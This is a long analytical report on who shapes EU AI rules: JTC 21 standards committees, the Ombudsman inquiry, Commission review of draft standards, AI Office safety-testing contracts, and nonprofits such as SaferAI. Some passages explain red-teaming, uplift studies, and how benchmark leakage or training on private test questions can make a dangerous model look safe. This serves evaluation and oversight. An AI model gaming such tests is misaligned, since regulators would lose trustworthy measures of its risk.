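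Even these lists give little information about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write anything. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explained how this favours large firms. Drafting often begins with no text and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the other participants then argue about that company's text.

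Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation has to present the position its national committee agreed on, but can do so with more or less enthusiasm. One expert told the campaigners that a delegation head can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

The campaigners also object that JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office and that Amazon sponsored the November plenary in Turin. The European Commission responded to the Dublin complaint that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. The choice of venue seems much less important than who leads delegations and who has a draft ready.

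The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 counts against the stronger claims of corporate control. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at the international level and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. One insider said large technology companies pushed hard to use the standard for the AI Act. They failed, though in large part because the Commission objected.

### Seats without votes

The four Annex III organisations are the EU's main remedy for the imbalance. In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission explains how much EU money they receive and what they do on JTC 21.

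| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover standards of every kind. The trade unions, whose members have a stake in how hiring software works, get the least. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the campaigners that collecting feedback while taking an active part in meetings is a full-time job.

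SBS's post leading Working Group 2 carries real influence because the group handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system complies), which account for much of the most important text. The inclusiveness task group, which SBS and ETUC proposed and ANEC now co-chairs, has less power over content.

None of the four organisations can vote, so a consumer expert who wins an argument in a working group still depends on national committees, which have hardly any consumer representatives. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations believe fragmented participation at national level harms their influence in Europe.

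Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies typically have more resources than nonprofits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". One nonprofit expert needed nine months just to get access to the documents. The campaign group had little reason to play down the problem, but it reported that the few civil society and independent experts on the committee still believed they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

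Public grants also create dependence, since the Commission funds organisations that may want to criticise it. But anyone can find out who funds ANEC and roughly how much they give, and this information is missing for consultants.

CEN and CENELEC already have to report on participation. CEN's 2025 report under the EU's standardisation regulation has a section on how national bodies represent small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. The Commission's request for AI standards also requires the two bodies to report every six months on how they have helped such groups take part. A breakdown of JTC 21's members by employer would not be a large addition.

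### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the complaint had to be about the Commission's failure to make them more open. The complaint asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, ensure that consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

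The legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the requested standards. The campaigners reasoned that if the standards are law, they should be written as openly as other laws.

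Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cited a sentence from the Commission's January response that denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their employers.

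In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the work in detail but still refused access to the documents. It argued that a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law and the 2024 ruling does not apply to them. The Commission said it must refuse because releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

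The argument is coherent, but it means that disclosure comes very late. EN 18286 became part of EU law in this sense on 14 October 2026. By its own reasoning, the Commission must now disclose the text to people who ask for it, but the enquiry and the formal vote are over, so those people can no longer influence that edition.

Anjinho also saw a gap in the argument. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The 2024 ruling neither requires their release nor rules out a public interest in them. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal instruments for requiring more transparency and how it would handle requests for such documents.

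The campaigners had already made one such request in May 2025, for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that the department concerned did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. The campaigners did not ask it to reconsider. Yet the Commission said in its January letter that the minutes go onto CEN-CENELEC's platform after each meeting, and in its later reply that five officials in the AI Office unit following the work have access to JTC 21's folders. Officials can apparently read the minutes even though the Commission is not considered to hold them. That may be a sound answer to a request for documents, but it leaves the public with less access than the Commission's description of an open process suggests.

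Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and issued "a series of suggestions", which the summary does not list.

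The decision went against the campaigners on most of their allegations about the Commission. It does not establish who sits on JTC 21, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct. In her April letter, Anjinho thanked the Commission for comprehensive documents, some from the standards bodies, but did not say whether they included a list of employers.

The Commission could act without a new law. Its request for AI standards already includes reporting duties, and in a future request it could ask for a public breakdown of members by employer and a declaration of clients from every consultant. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, though they usually accept such requests. Because the Commission has not yet requested standards for frontier models, it could include these conditions from the start.

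The Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace the regulation that governs the standards system, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the think tank OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the member states could use the new law to provide a firmer solution, by requiring consultants to name their clients whatever CEN-CENELEC's internal rules say.

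## Paid advisers to the European Commission

A rule requiring consultants to name their clients would cover the people whom companies send to JTC 21. The Commission also hires its own outside experts. Harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultants check whether a draft standard fits the law it is meant to support, but for the AI Act the Commission assigned this work to its own staff. It outsourced much of the testing to the AI Office's contractors, who build tests for the dangers of frontier models.

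### What a HAS consultant checks

A HAS consultant checks a draft standard against the law and the Commission's request, using a checklist the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it uses these consultants especially when it lacks the expertise to assess a standard itself.

Some of the criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law is vague. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it also should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. Suppose a draft requires the maker of the hiring software to reduce errors until the remaining risk is "acceptable". That repeats Article 9 and leaves the choice open. If the draft instead sets a maximum error rate of 2%, a consultant could object that the committee has decided what the law means. The risk management draft is between these two, since it gives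 companies a method for choosing their own limit, and careful consultants might disagree about whether it passes.

Tests should be reproducible and let a company demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Two laboratories that test the hiring software on the same applications should therefore get about the same error rate. A clause that has a panel of experts judge whether the results seem fair would probably fall short of this requirement, unless it also specified who sits on the panel and what they look at. The requirement is awkward because Pouget and colleagues expect standards in this field to rely on expert judgement.

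Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. This criterion suits a product such as a toy, but Article 17 of the AI Act and nearly all of EN 18286 are about the company. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, so its officials must have read the criterion loosely or treated quality management as an exception. They may have to do the same for the clause on staff competence in the risk management draft.

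A negative assessment does not bind the Commission. The consultants' checks "inform" its decision on citation, so officials could cite a standard that a consultant had faulted. They probably seldom would, because a department that hires a consultant for expertise it lacks is badly placed to overrule that consultant on a technical point. If the Commission refuses citation, the committee can revise the text and try again. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write its own common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

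The older system seems to have caught many faults late. Citing its June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation regulation, the European Commission wrote that when it relied on HAS consultants, standards commonly arrived with quality problems that led to rejections or further revisions. It credits its observers on JTC 21 with finding such problems earlier. This doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the consultants, since the committees wrote the faulty drafts and a high rejection rate can also mean that the reviewer is strict. The Commission was also defending its new arrangement when it made the comparison.

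### EY and the trial review of February 2025

The consultancy EY (Ernst & Young) had reviewed other harmonised standards for the Commission. It also had people on JTC 21 and worked for several companies in the industry. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a possible conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

One EY employee could help to write a clause in JTC 21, a colleague could check it for the Commission, and a third could charge the maker of the hiring software for advice on following it. A large consultancy can keep these teams apart, and all three people might do honest work. But outsiders cannot find out which clients the consultants on JTC 21 serve, so they would have to trust that the teams were separate.

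In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission did not mention EY and said it used its own staff because they had the skills. It said that two units of the AI Office have technical knowledge of AI and experience with standards, and can call on the Joint Research Centre. It added that a trial in February 2025 had confirmed it had the necessary expertise. The campaigners had already published the news about EY in January, so the trial cannot have been the reason for excluding that firm, though the Commission may have used it to decide whether to hire a different one.

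For the trial, about a dozen officials from the Joint Research Centre and three units of DG CNECT, the department that contains the AI Office, read and commented on all the draft harmonised standards. Using the HAS consultants' checklist, they found faults mainly in the requirements' level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The Commission does not say whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. Too vague seems more likely, because the Act leaves so much open and committees find it hard to agree on specifics. A consultant with a single draft could easily miss problems of fit between the standards, which can only be noticed by comparing drafts. The maker of the hiring software will need the standards on risk, data and bias at the same time. If one standard counts errors across all applicants and another counts them separately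 for people with career breaks, the company could pass one test and fail the other.

The review also came early enough to be useful, about eight months before the enquiry on EN 18286. That draft still received a negative vote in January 2026, but national bodies can object for reasons unrelated to the Commission's checklist.

### In-house or hired review

The officials know the Act better than most consultants could, because they oversee it. Some of their colleagues also have practical experience with models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. The officials are more likely to lack knowledge of the places where people use high-risk systems. Someone who has run recruitment for a large employer would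 notice things about a test of hiring software that a lawyer or machine learning specialist would miss.

EN 18286 is the only case from which to judge how quickly the Commission can cite an AI standard. It cited that one quickly, but its officials had been following the text for years and had no other finished AI standard to assess. The remaining standards may arrive close together in 2027. By then the AI Office will also have other work, because the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). Hiring consultants for a busy few months is easier than recruiting officials.

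Officials have no clients, but they do have an interest in the outcome. They want standards to exist before the high-risk rules apply, and some will be judging text they helped to shape through their comments. Someone outside the project might be stricter. This still seems a smaller problem than EY's position would have been, because outsiders can challenge the Commission through the Ombudsman or the European Parliament but cannot inspect a consultancy's client list.

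In-house review looks like the better choice for AI standards, mainly because it avoids consultants' conflicts of interest. If a backlog develops, the Commission can still bring in HAS consultants, preferably ones with no AI clients and no seat on JTC 21.

### What the AI Office bought

In 2025 the AI Office sought outside help with frontier models by inviting bids for "technical assistance for AI safety", a set of contracts worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and bids were due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

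The European Commission's tender notice, published as *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, ties the work to enforcement of the Act. The Act lets the AI Office monitor providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. The Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The notice divides the work into six lots. SamuelK (2025), who works in EU procurement support, gives the value of each lot in the post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

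| Lot | Subject | Value | Who won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Apparently a consortium led by Capgemini |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead contractor unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
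| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Apparently a group that includes Technopolis |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The names in the table come from the winners' own announcements. The Commission may have named the other winners in award notices, which EU buyers normally publish for contracts of this size.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists the members of the first group. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for test engineering. The work is due to last three years.

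The sociotechnical contract also runs for about three years, from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names collaborators including the Dutch research organisation TNO, academics from Leiden and Oxford, and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, which also takes part in JTC 21.

The cyber contract became public much later. Capgemini (2026) announced on 5 November that it would lead a consortium on AI safety and cyber risk. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) lists its partners as the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. The Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect three months earlier, though the work may have begun before the announcement.

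SamuelK complained that EU contracts for AI work kept going to the same consultancies, which were good at the paperwork but knew little about the subject. SamuelK's employer sells help with bids, so it gains when more organisations apply, but the worry was reasonable. The known results are mixed. A specialist nonprofit leads the CBRN work, a large technology consultancy leads the cyber work, and Technopolis, a policy consultancy, has brought in technical specialists.

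The sums are modest. Spread evenly over three years, the CBRN contract would pay six organisations at most €600,000 a year in total, an average of €100,000 each. That might cover one experienced specialist at each, with little left for laboratory studies.

### Testing models and advising on rules

For each of the five areas of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes serious. They build new tests and adapt public ones. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments, and regularly brief the AI Office on new models and incidents. On request, they carry out more complex evaluations, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something harmful) and uplift studies.

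An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers might give a harmless laboratory exercise to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only ordinary internet access. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Someone must then decide whether 10 points is too much, just as someone must decide what counts as "acceptable" for hiring software.

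The workshops are supposed to produce such thresholds. The contractors cannot make them binding, and only the Commission can act against a provider. But a company that knows the AI Office's threshold will probably stay below it, so the threshold could have much the same effect as a clause in a standard without going through a public enquiry or a vote by national bodies. There is a good argument for letting the AI Office set thresholds this way. Martino Lena observes that it enforces the law using definitions that still depend partly on the providers' own criteria, and specialists it pays could help it develop criteria of its own.

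The Commission is to keep the new tests private. This stops developers from training a model on the questions, which would make a dangerous model look safe or a mediocre one look capable. But it also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests. A provider whose model does badly would want to know whether the test was sound before restricting the model, so the AI Office will need a way to demonstrate the test's quality without revealing the questions.

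The Commission reviews standards itself because its officials routinely compare texts with laws. It pays outsiders for this work because few officials can judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone culture a pathogen, and the people who can are in demand elsewhere. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). That experience should help the AI Office, but if both governments depend on the same few specialists, both could miss a danger that those specialists overlook.

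Technopolis has worked more directly on the rules. It helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and later won a contract to develop evaluations for enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret the Code's Commitment 8, under which a provider must decide who within the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks. It includes a detailed checklist that companies will probably follow. The publication record lists only DG CNECT as the author, so it is unclear whether outside experts contributed.

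The tender notice's description of the work contains no conflict-of-interest terms, which EU buyers usually put in the detailed specifications and the contract. These terms matter here because Capgemini and Wavestone are commercial consultancies, and even a nonprofit may take money from AI developers for safety research. A contractor might be asked to test a client's model, or might learn the contents of the private tests while advising a developer on how to pass them.

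The AI Office has already considered evaluators' independence more generally. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outsiders who evaluate models with systemic risk. It would be odd to ask less of evaluators who work for the regulator. At a minimum, it would be sensible to bar contractors from testing their own clients' models and to require them to declare any payments from frontier developers, including grants.

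## Nonprofit specialists who write safety text for standards

SaferAI, a partner in the AI Office's CBRN contract, also helps write standards. SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab are both small nonprofits that try to get frontier AI safety research into committee texts. SaferAI has someone in editing posts inside the committees, while the Lab's main public product is a catalogue of ready-made text that any committee member can copy.

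### SaferAI

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in France in 2023. Its work on AI risk management includes standards, policy advice, published ratings of AI companies' safety practices, and research estimating how a model could change the risk of a cyberattack. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI advises governments and companies and co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.

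James Gealy leads the standards work. He spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft at companies including Northrop Grumman and Airbus. According to his OECD profile, *James Gealy*, he trained satellite operators and helped test and launch the spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), an introduction to a podcast interview with him, mentions the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster as an inspiration for his approach to risk and quality management.

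Some of that experience should carry over well. Spacecraft are hard to repair after launch, so engineers have to write test procedures that a colleague can follow exactly, and agree beforehand on what counts as a pass. A standard needs the same kind of writing. The experience helps less with setting pass marks, because an engineer can calculate the load a bracket must bear, but nobody has comparable figures for a model that might help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

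Gealy co-leads the JTC 21 project that produced the draft risk management standard, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. In SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, he edits a specification on testing large language models. Campos is a technical expert at the European and international levels, according to SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025). SaferAI attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary through national delegations, ETUC reported. Like other participants, it therefore depends on national committees for votes.

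An editor puts a group's decisions into words, and people tend to leave clear, inoffensive sentences alone. This gives the editor some influence over whatever the group does not dispute, but much less over contested points. A Microsoft employee held the equivalent posts for ISO/IEC 42001 and still could not get it accepted for the AI Act.

### The AI Standards Lab

The Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research, according to The Nonlinear Library. Koen Holtman, who led it, co-wrote the guide to standard setting by Pouget and colleagues and has represented the Netherlands on JTC 21.

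The Lab planned to start by converting parts of a UC Berkeley risk profile into contributions to JTC 21. Barrett, Newman and colleagues have since published a newer version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

The Lab's co-founder Gil, an engineer who had worked on surgical robots, has since moved to an advisory role. Gil describes the Lab as an American tax-exempt charity that has received more than $1 million, and says it supports EU standards and was "a key contributor" to the final Code of Practice.

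*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, October 2024) catalogues things that could lead to harm from general-purpose AI and measures that could reduce that harm. Its short entries are in the public domain, so a committee can paste one into a draft without asking permission or giving credit. It mostly leaves out measures that ISO/IEC 42001 and a few other standards already cover.

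The entries explain what each measure is but, by design, not when anyone should use it. This probably makes them easier to accept, since a company and a consumer group can agree on what red-teaming means even if they disagree about who has to do it. The committee still has to decide when each measure should be used, which is harder than defining it.

### From a finding to a clause

One group of entries concerns benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Researchers have found that a model can do well on a benchmark because it saw the questions and answers in training. Gipiškis and colleagues list this "benchmark leakage" as a source of risk because it makes the test results unreliable.

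They describe how a developer can compare the training data with known benchmarks and remove any overlap, or publish a report on the amount of overlap. Benchmark creators can help by adding a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that is easy to search for.

To turn this into a requirement, someone has to decide who acts, when, and what evidence they keep. An illustrative clause might read:

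> Before using a benchmark result as evidence that a risk is acceptable, the provider shall search the model's training data for the benchmark's questions and answers. The provider shall record the search method, the number of matching items, and the model's score with and without them.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks only a recommendation. The clause also omits words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which an auditor could not check.

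Suppose a provider tests its model on a benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 940, a failure rate of 6%. The search then finds 400 of the requests in the training data, all of which the model refused. It refused only 540 of the other 600, so its failure rate on unseen requests is 10%. If the provider had set a limit of 8% in advance, the model would pass on the full benchmark but fail on the unseen requests, which give the meaningful result.

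An auditor could check this in an afternoon or two. The calculation is easy to repeat from the individual results. To test the search, the auditor could hide 50 benchmark questions in a copy of some training data and count how many the provider's software finds. If it finds only 20, the reported overlap of 400 is probably far too low.

The clause has weaknesses. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that translation can hide leakage, so a provider that searches only for the English wording might honestly report no matches even if the model trained on a French copy. The 400 leaked requests may also have been easier to refuse, so leakage may not explain the whole gap between the two failure rates. The score on the other 600 is still the better evidence, but the auditor should not treat it as exact.

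Someone outside the working group has to submit the clause as a national comment, normally on a form with spaces for the passage, the objection and the replacement wording. The replacement wording matters most, because an editor can paste in a finished sentence but can't do that with a comment that the draft "should say more about leakage".

Someone then has to defend the proposed text. A company that builds products on another firm's model will object, with good reason, that it has never seen the training data. The expert could let such companies rely on a report from the model's developer, or use a private test that the developer could not have trained on. A developer may object that its training data are a trade secret. In that case, the auditor could supply search terms and watch the developer run them.

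Somebody may also object that the whole idea is too experimental. The Commission's standardisation request defines the state of the art as what people accept "as good practice in technology", which need not include research at an experimental stage. The catalogue labels its less mature measures as experimental, including constant tracking of benchmark leaks but not searching for overlap or reporting it. An expert who leaves constant tracking out of the clause can therefore answer the objection much more easily.

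A standards group might weaken a specialist's proposed clause by changing "shall" to "should", or move it to an informative annex, where the advice on consulting affected people ended up in EN 18286. Large companies often send several people who can share the work, while a nonprofit may have only one, who is also editing another document.

### Company frameworks and standards compared

AI companies wrote much of the best material on frontier risks for their own use. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The memo followed a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 23 authors include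 three people from SaferAI and Holtman from the AI Standards Lab.

| Question | Company frameworks in 2025 | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to examine | Mostly a list fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons | A systematic search for risks |
| Where to set the limit | Usually a dangerous capability described in words | Criteria tied to how likely and how severe the harm is |
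| When to test more thoroughly | At some companies, when early warning signs appear | Little specific guidance |
| When the text changes | When the company decides | ISO reviews its standards every five years |

The most useful finding is that the company frameworks have no risk limits like those in aviation. Aviation rules allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The companies define worrying capabilities, but they rarely explain how these relate to the chance or scale of harm, or whether a "high" level for cyberattacks is as bad as a "high" level for biological weapons.

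A developer might find, for example, that its model raises volunteers' success rate on a laboratory task by ten percentage points. To work out the risk, the developer also has to estimate how many people would attempt the dangerous version of the task and what would happen if they succeeded. Those estimates will be rough, but without them the developer cannot explain why it set its limit at ten points rather than five or twenty.

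General standards such as ISO 31000 also have gaps. They do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, although some of the companies do, and they rarely provide for outside testing. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards' structure with the companies' specific triggers and safeguards.

The comparison relied on what the companies had published, and the memo says repeatedly that they may do more in private. This may not matter much for writing standards, because an auditor cannot rely on an unwritten practice either. No author lists an AI developer as an affiliation, so there was no co-author from the five companies to correct a misreading.

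A company can also change its own framework more easily than it can change a standard. Campos gave an example from 2025, when Anthropic removed insider threats from the definition of one of its security levels about ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its mind about the risk. Campos accepted that this might be partly true, but suspected that Anthropic had also found the protection too difficult to finish in time. Under a standard, Anthropic would have had to persuade a committee or admit that it did not comply.

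### What SC 42 is drafting

JTC 21's current standards are for high-risk systems, as Hallensleben (2025) noted in slides for a Danish event, so it is not the obvious place to use these findings. SC 42 can write about models whenever its members agree to, because it does not depend on a request from the Commission.

It has at least three relevant projects. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, lists ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, and the 42119 series, on testing AI. Gealy edits part 8 of that series, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming large language models. A clause on benchmark leakage would fit well there, although the draft is not public.

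The project closest to frontier safety is also the least advanced. In May 2026, Z/Yen reported that Gealy was leading a "preliminary work item" on AI safety, which covers models as well as the systems and applications that companies build on them. Committees use preliminary work items to explore a subject before members vote on whether to start a formal project, so this one may never produce a standard. SaferAI therefore leads two of the three projects. Gil's description of the AI Standards Lab mentions only European work.

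It is unclear how much SC 42 can usefully require yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), whose authors include people from both nonprofits, sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree about what works, some because a common safety practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should.

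A standard can help most with the last kind. For instance, few organisations systematically list the ways people could misuse their models, and a committee could require them to. Where scientists disagree, a detailed requirement could commit companies to a poor method for five years, so a committee would do better to ask them to justify the method they chose.

If the preliminary item becomes a standard, Europe may repeat the argument it had over ISO/IEC 42001, because JTC 21 would have a finished international text to adopt if the Commission requested standards for frontier models. The outcome could be different this time if Gealy's group follows *Open Problems*, which gives priority to the product-safety definition of risk, which concerns harm to people, over ISO's "effect of uncertainty". The Commission would then lose its clearest reason to object.

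### Tracing proposals into adopted text

The Code of Practice offers the best chance of tracing these groups' ideas, because the final text is public. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) set out SaferAI's approach in February 2025. It has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The Code followed in July. Its safety commitments, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), start with identifying risks, then move to analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and mitigating them. A later commitment covers who is responsible.

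ISO 31000 has nearly the same steps as the Code and SaferAI's framework, so the match between the two is weak evidence that the Code drew on the framework. Work on the Code had also started months before SaferAI published its framework. Campos said that the Code had "largely improved upon" the framework, but that comment is about quality and doesn't establish where the text came from.

More specific provisions are better evidence. The Code commits companies to write a scenario for each systemic risk and estimate how large the risk is. Campos singled out both as changes from normal practice, since companies other than Meta almost never published their scenarios and none published estimates. SaferAI works on this kind of risk modelling, so it plausibly pushed for these provisions. But other specialists wanted them too, including some who led the drafting, and the final text does not show who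 asked first.

Gil's claim for the AI Standards Lab is harder to assess because Gil does not point to any passage, and the Lab's licence let anyone copy an entry without crediting it. A reader could compare the catalogue's wording with each draft of the Code. Distinctive phrases in both would be good evidence for the claim, but the comparison would miss ideas that someone had rewritten.

Outsiders can see what post Gealy holds on the European risk management standard, but not what he proposed. CEN-CENELEC began the project in April 2024 and released the draft for comment in May 2026, and the working drafts from the two years between are confidential. The draft excludes risks to the organisation itself, as someone from SaferAI would presumably want. But the AI Act's definition of risk also supports that exclusion, so the committee might well have included it without him.

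The Lab published its catalogue before taking it to a committee, so the confidentiality rules evidently do not prevent a group from doing this with its ideas. The recommendations in the October 2025 memo could be used in the same way. If an SC 42 standard eventually requires companies to tie their capability limits to the likelihood and severity of harm, readers will at least know that Gealy and his co-authors had already asked for this publicly.

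### Who pays for the work

Both organisations rely on donors who worry about severe risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures lists a $200,000 grant to the AI Standards Lab, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended. Gil reports more than five times that much funding but does not name the other sources.

SaferAI discloses less about its funding. On its grant page on Manifund, a funding platform, it says it cannot publish a detailed list of its funders "for various reasons". It says it has several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field and might be able to give more details in private.

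Having several funders protects SaferAI if one withdraws. It protects less against the funders sharing the same outlook. Donors who all worry about engineered pandemics could steer a committee's few safety specialists towards that subject and away from others, such as errors in hiring software. The Lab's catalogue covers bias, privacy and the environment as well as weapons and cyberattacks, which is some evidence that this has not happened there.

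The field is also very small, so a few people may fund, employ and review one another. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, allocated most of a remaining grant budget of about $125,000 to SaferAI through Manifund, and reported no significant relationship with its team. FAR.AI now leads the CBRN consortium that SaferAI belongs to, though nothing in this case is improper.

SaferAI's combination of roles deserves more attention than it has had. SaferAI helps write standards, rates companies' safety frameworks, co-wrote G42's framework, and now works for the regulator. The Commission kept EY from assessing AI standards because of a similar combination. SaferAI is far smaller than EY and its contract concerns tests of models, so the conflict is milder. But Campos did not mention whether G42 paid for the help, and a company that SaferAI rates poorly might reasonably want to know.

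A committee could also lose its editor halfway through a draft if a grant ran out. The risk management project took about two years to produce a draft for comment, longer than many grants last. Gleave reported that Campos drew no salary from SaferAI and lived on other grants, and that the organisation could use at least €2 million more. Gleave also thought that its leaders were inexperienced and had taken on too many kinds of project.

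The case for making consultants name their clients applies equally to nonprofits and their donors. SaferAI may have donors who insist on anonymity, but it could name the others and disclose what share of its income comes from anonymous sources, along with any payments from AI companies.

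## Independent experts and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Thirteen outside experts wrote the clauses of the Code of Practice themselves and chose which comments to accept, whereas specialists on JTC 21 propose clauses to a committee that works by consensus. Nine of the thirteen handled safety and security, the part that applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Their drafts are public, and they gave reasons for many of their changes in the second, so outsiders can follow arguments that the European standards bodies would have kept confidential.

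### How the AI Office chose the drafters

On 30 July 2024, the European AI Office published its *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* of the Code. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer to chair one of four working groups, and the AI Office chose among them based on their expertise, independence and ability to run such a process. Applicants could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interests. The AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations.

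Someone with shares in OpenAI would clearly fail this test. "Other interest" could also cover an academic whose laboratory takes grants from a developer, or a nonprofit researcher whose donors all worry about the same risks, so those cases depended largely on the AI Office's judgement.

The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, although the work took time every week and became intensive around each draft. As on JTC 21, unpaid work favours people whose employer or grant can support them.

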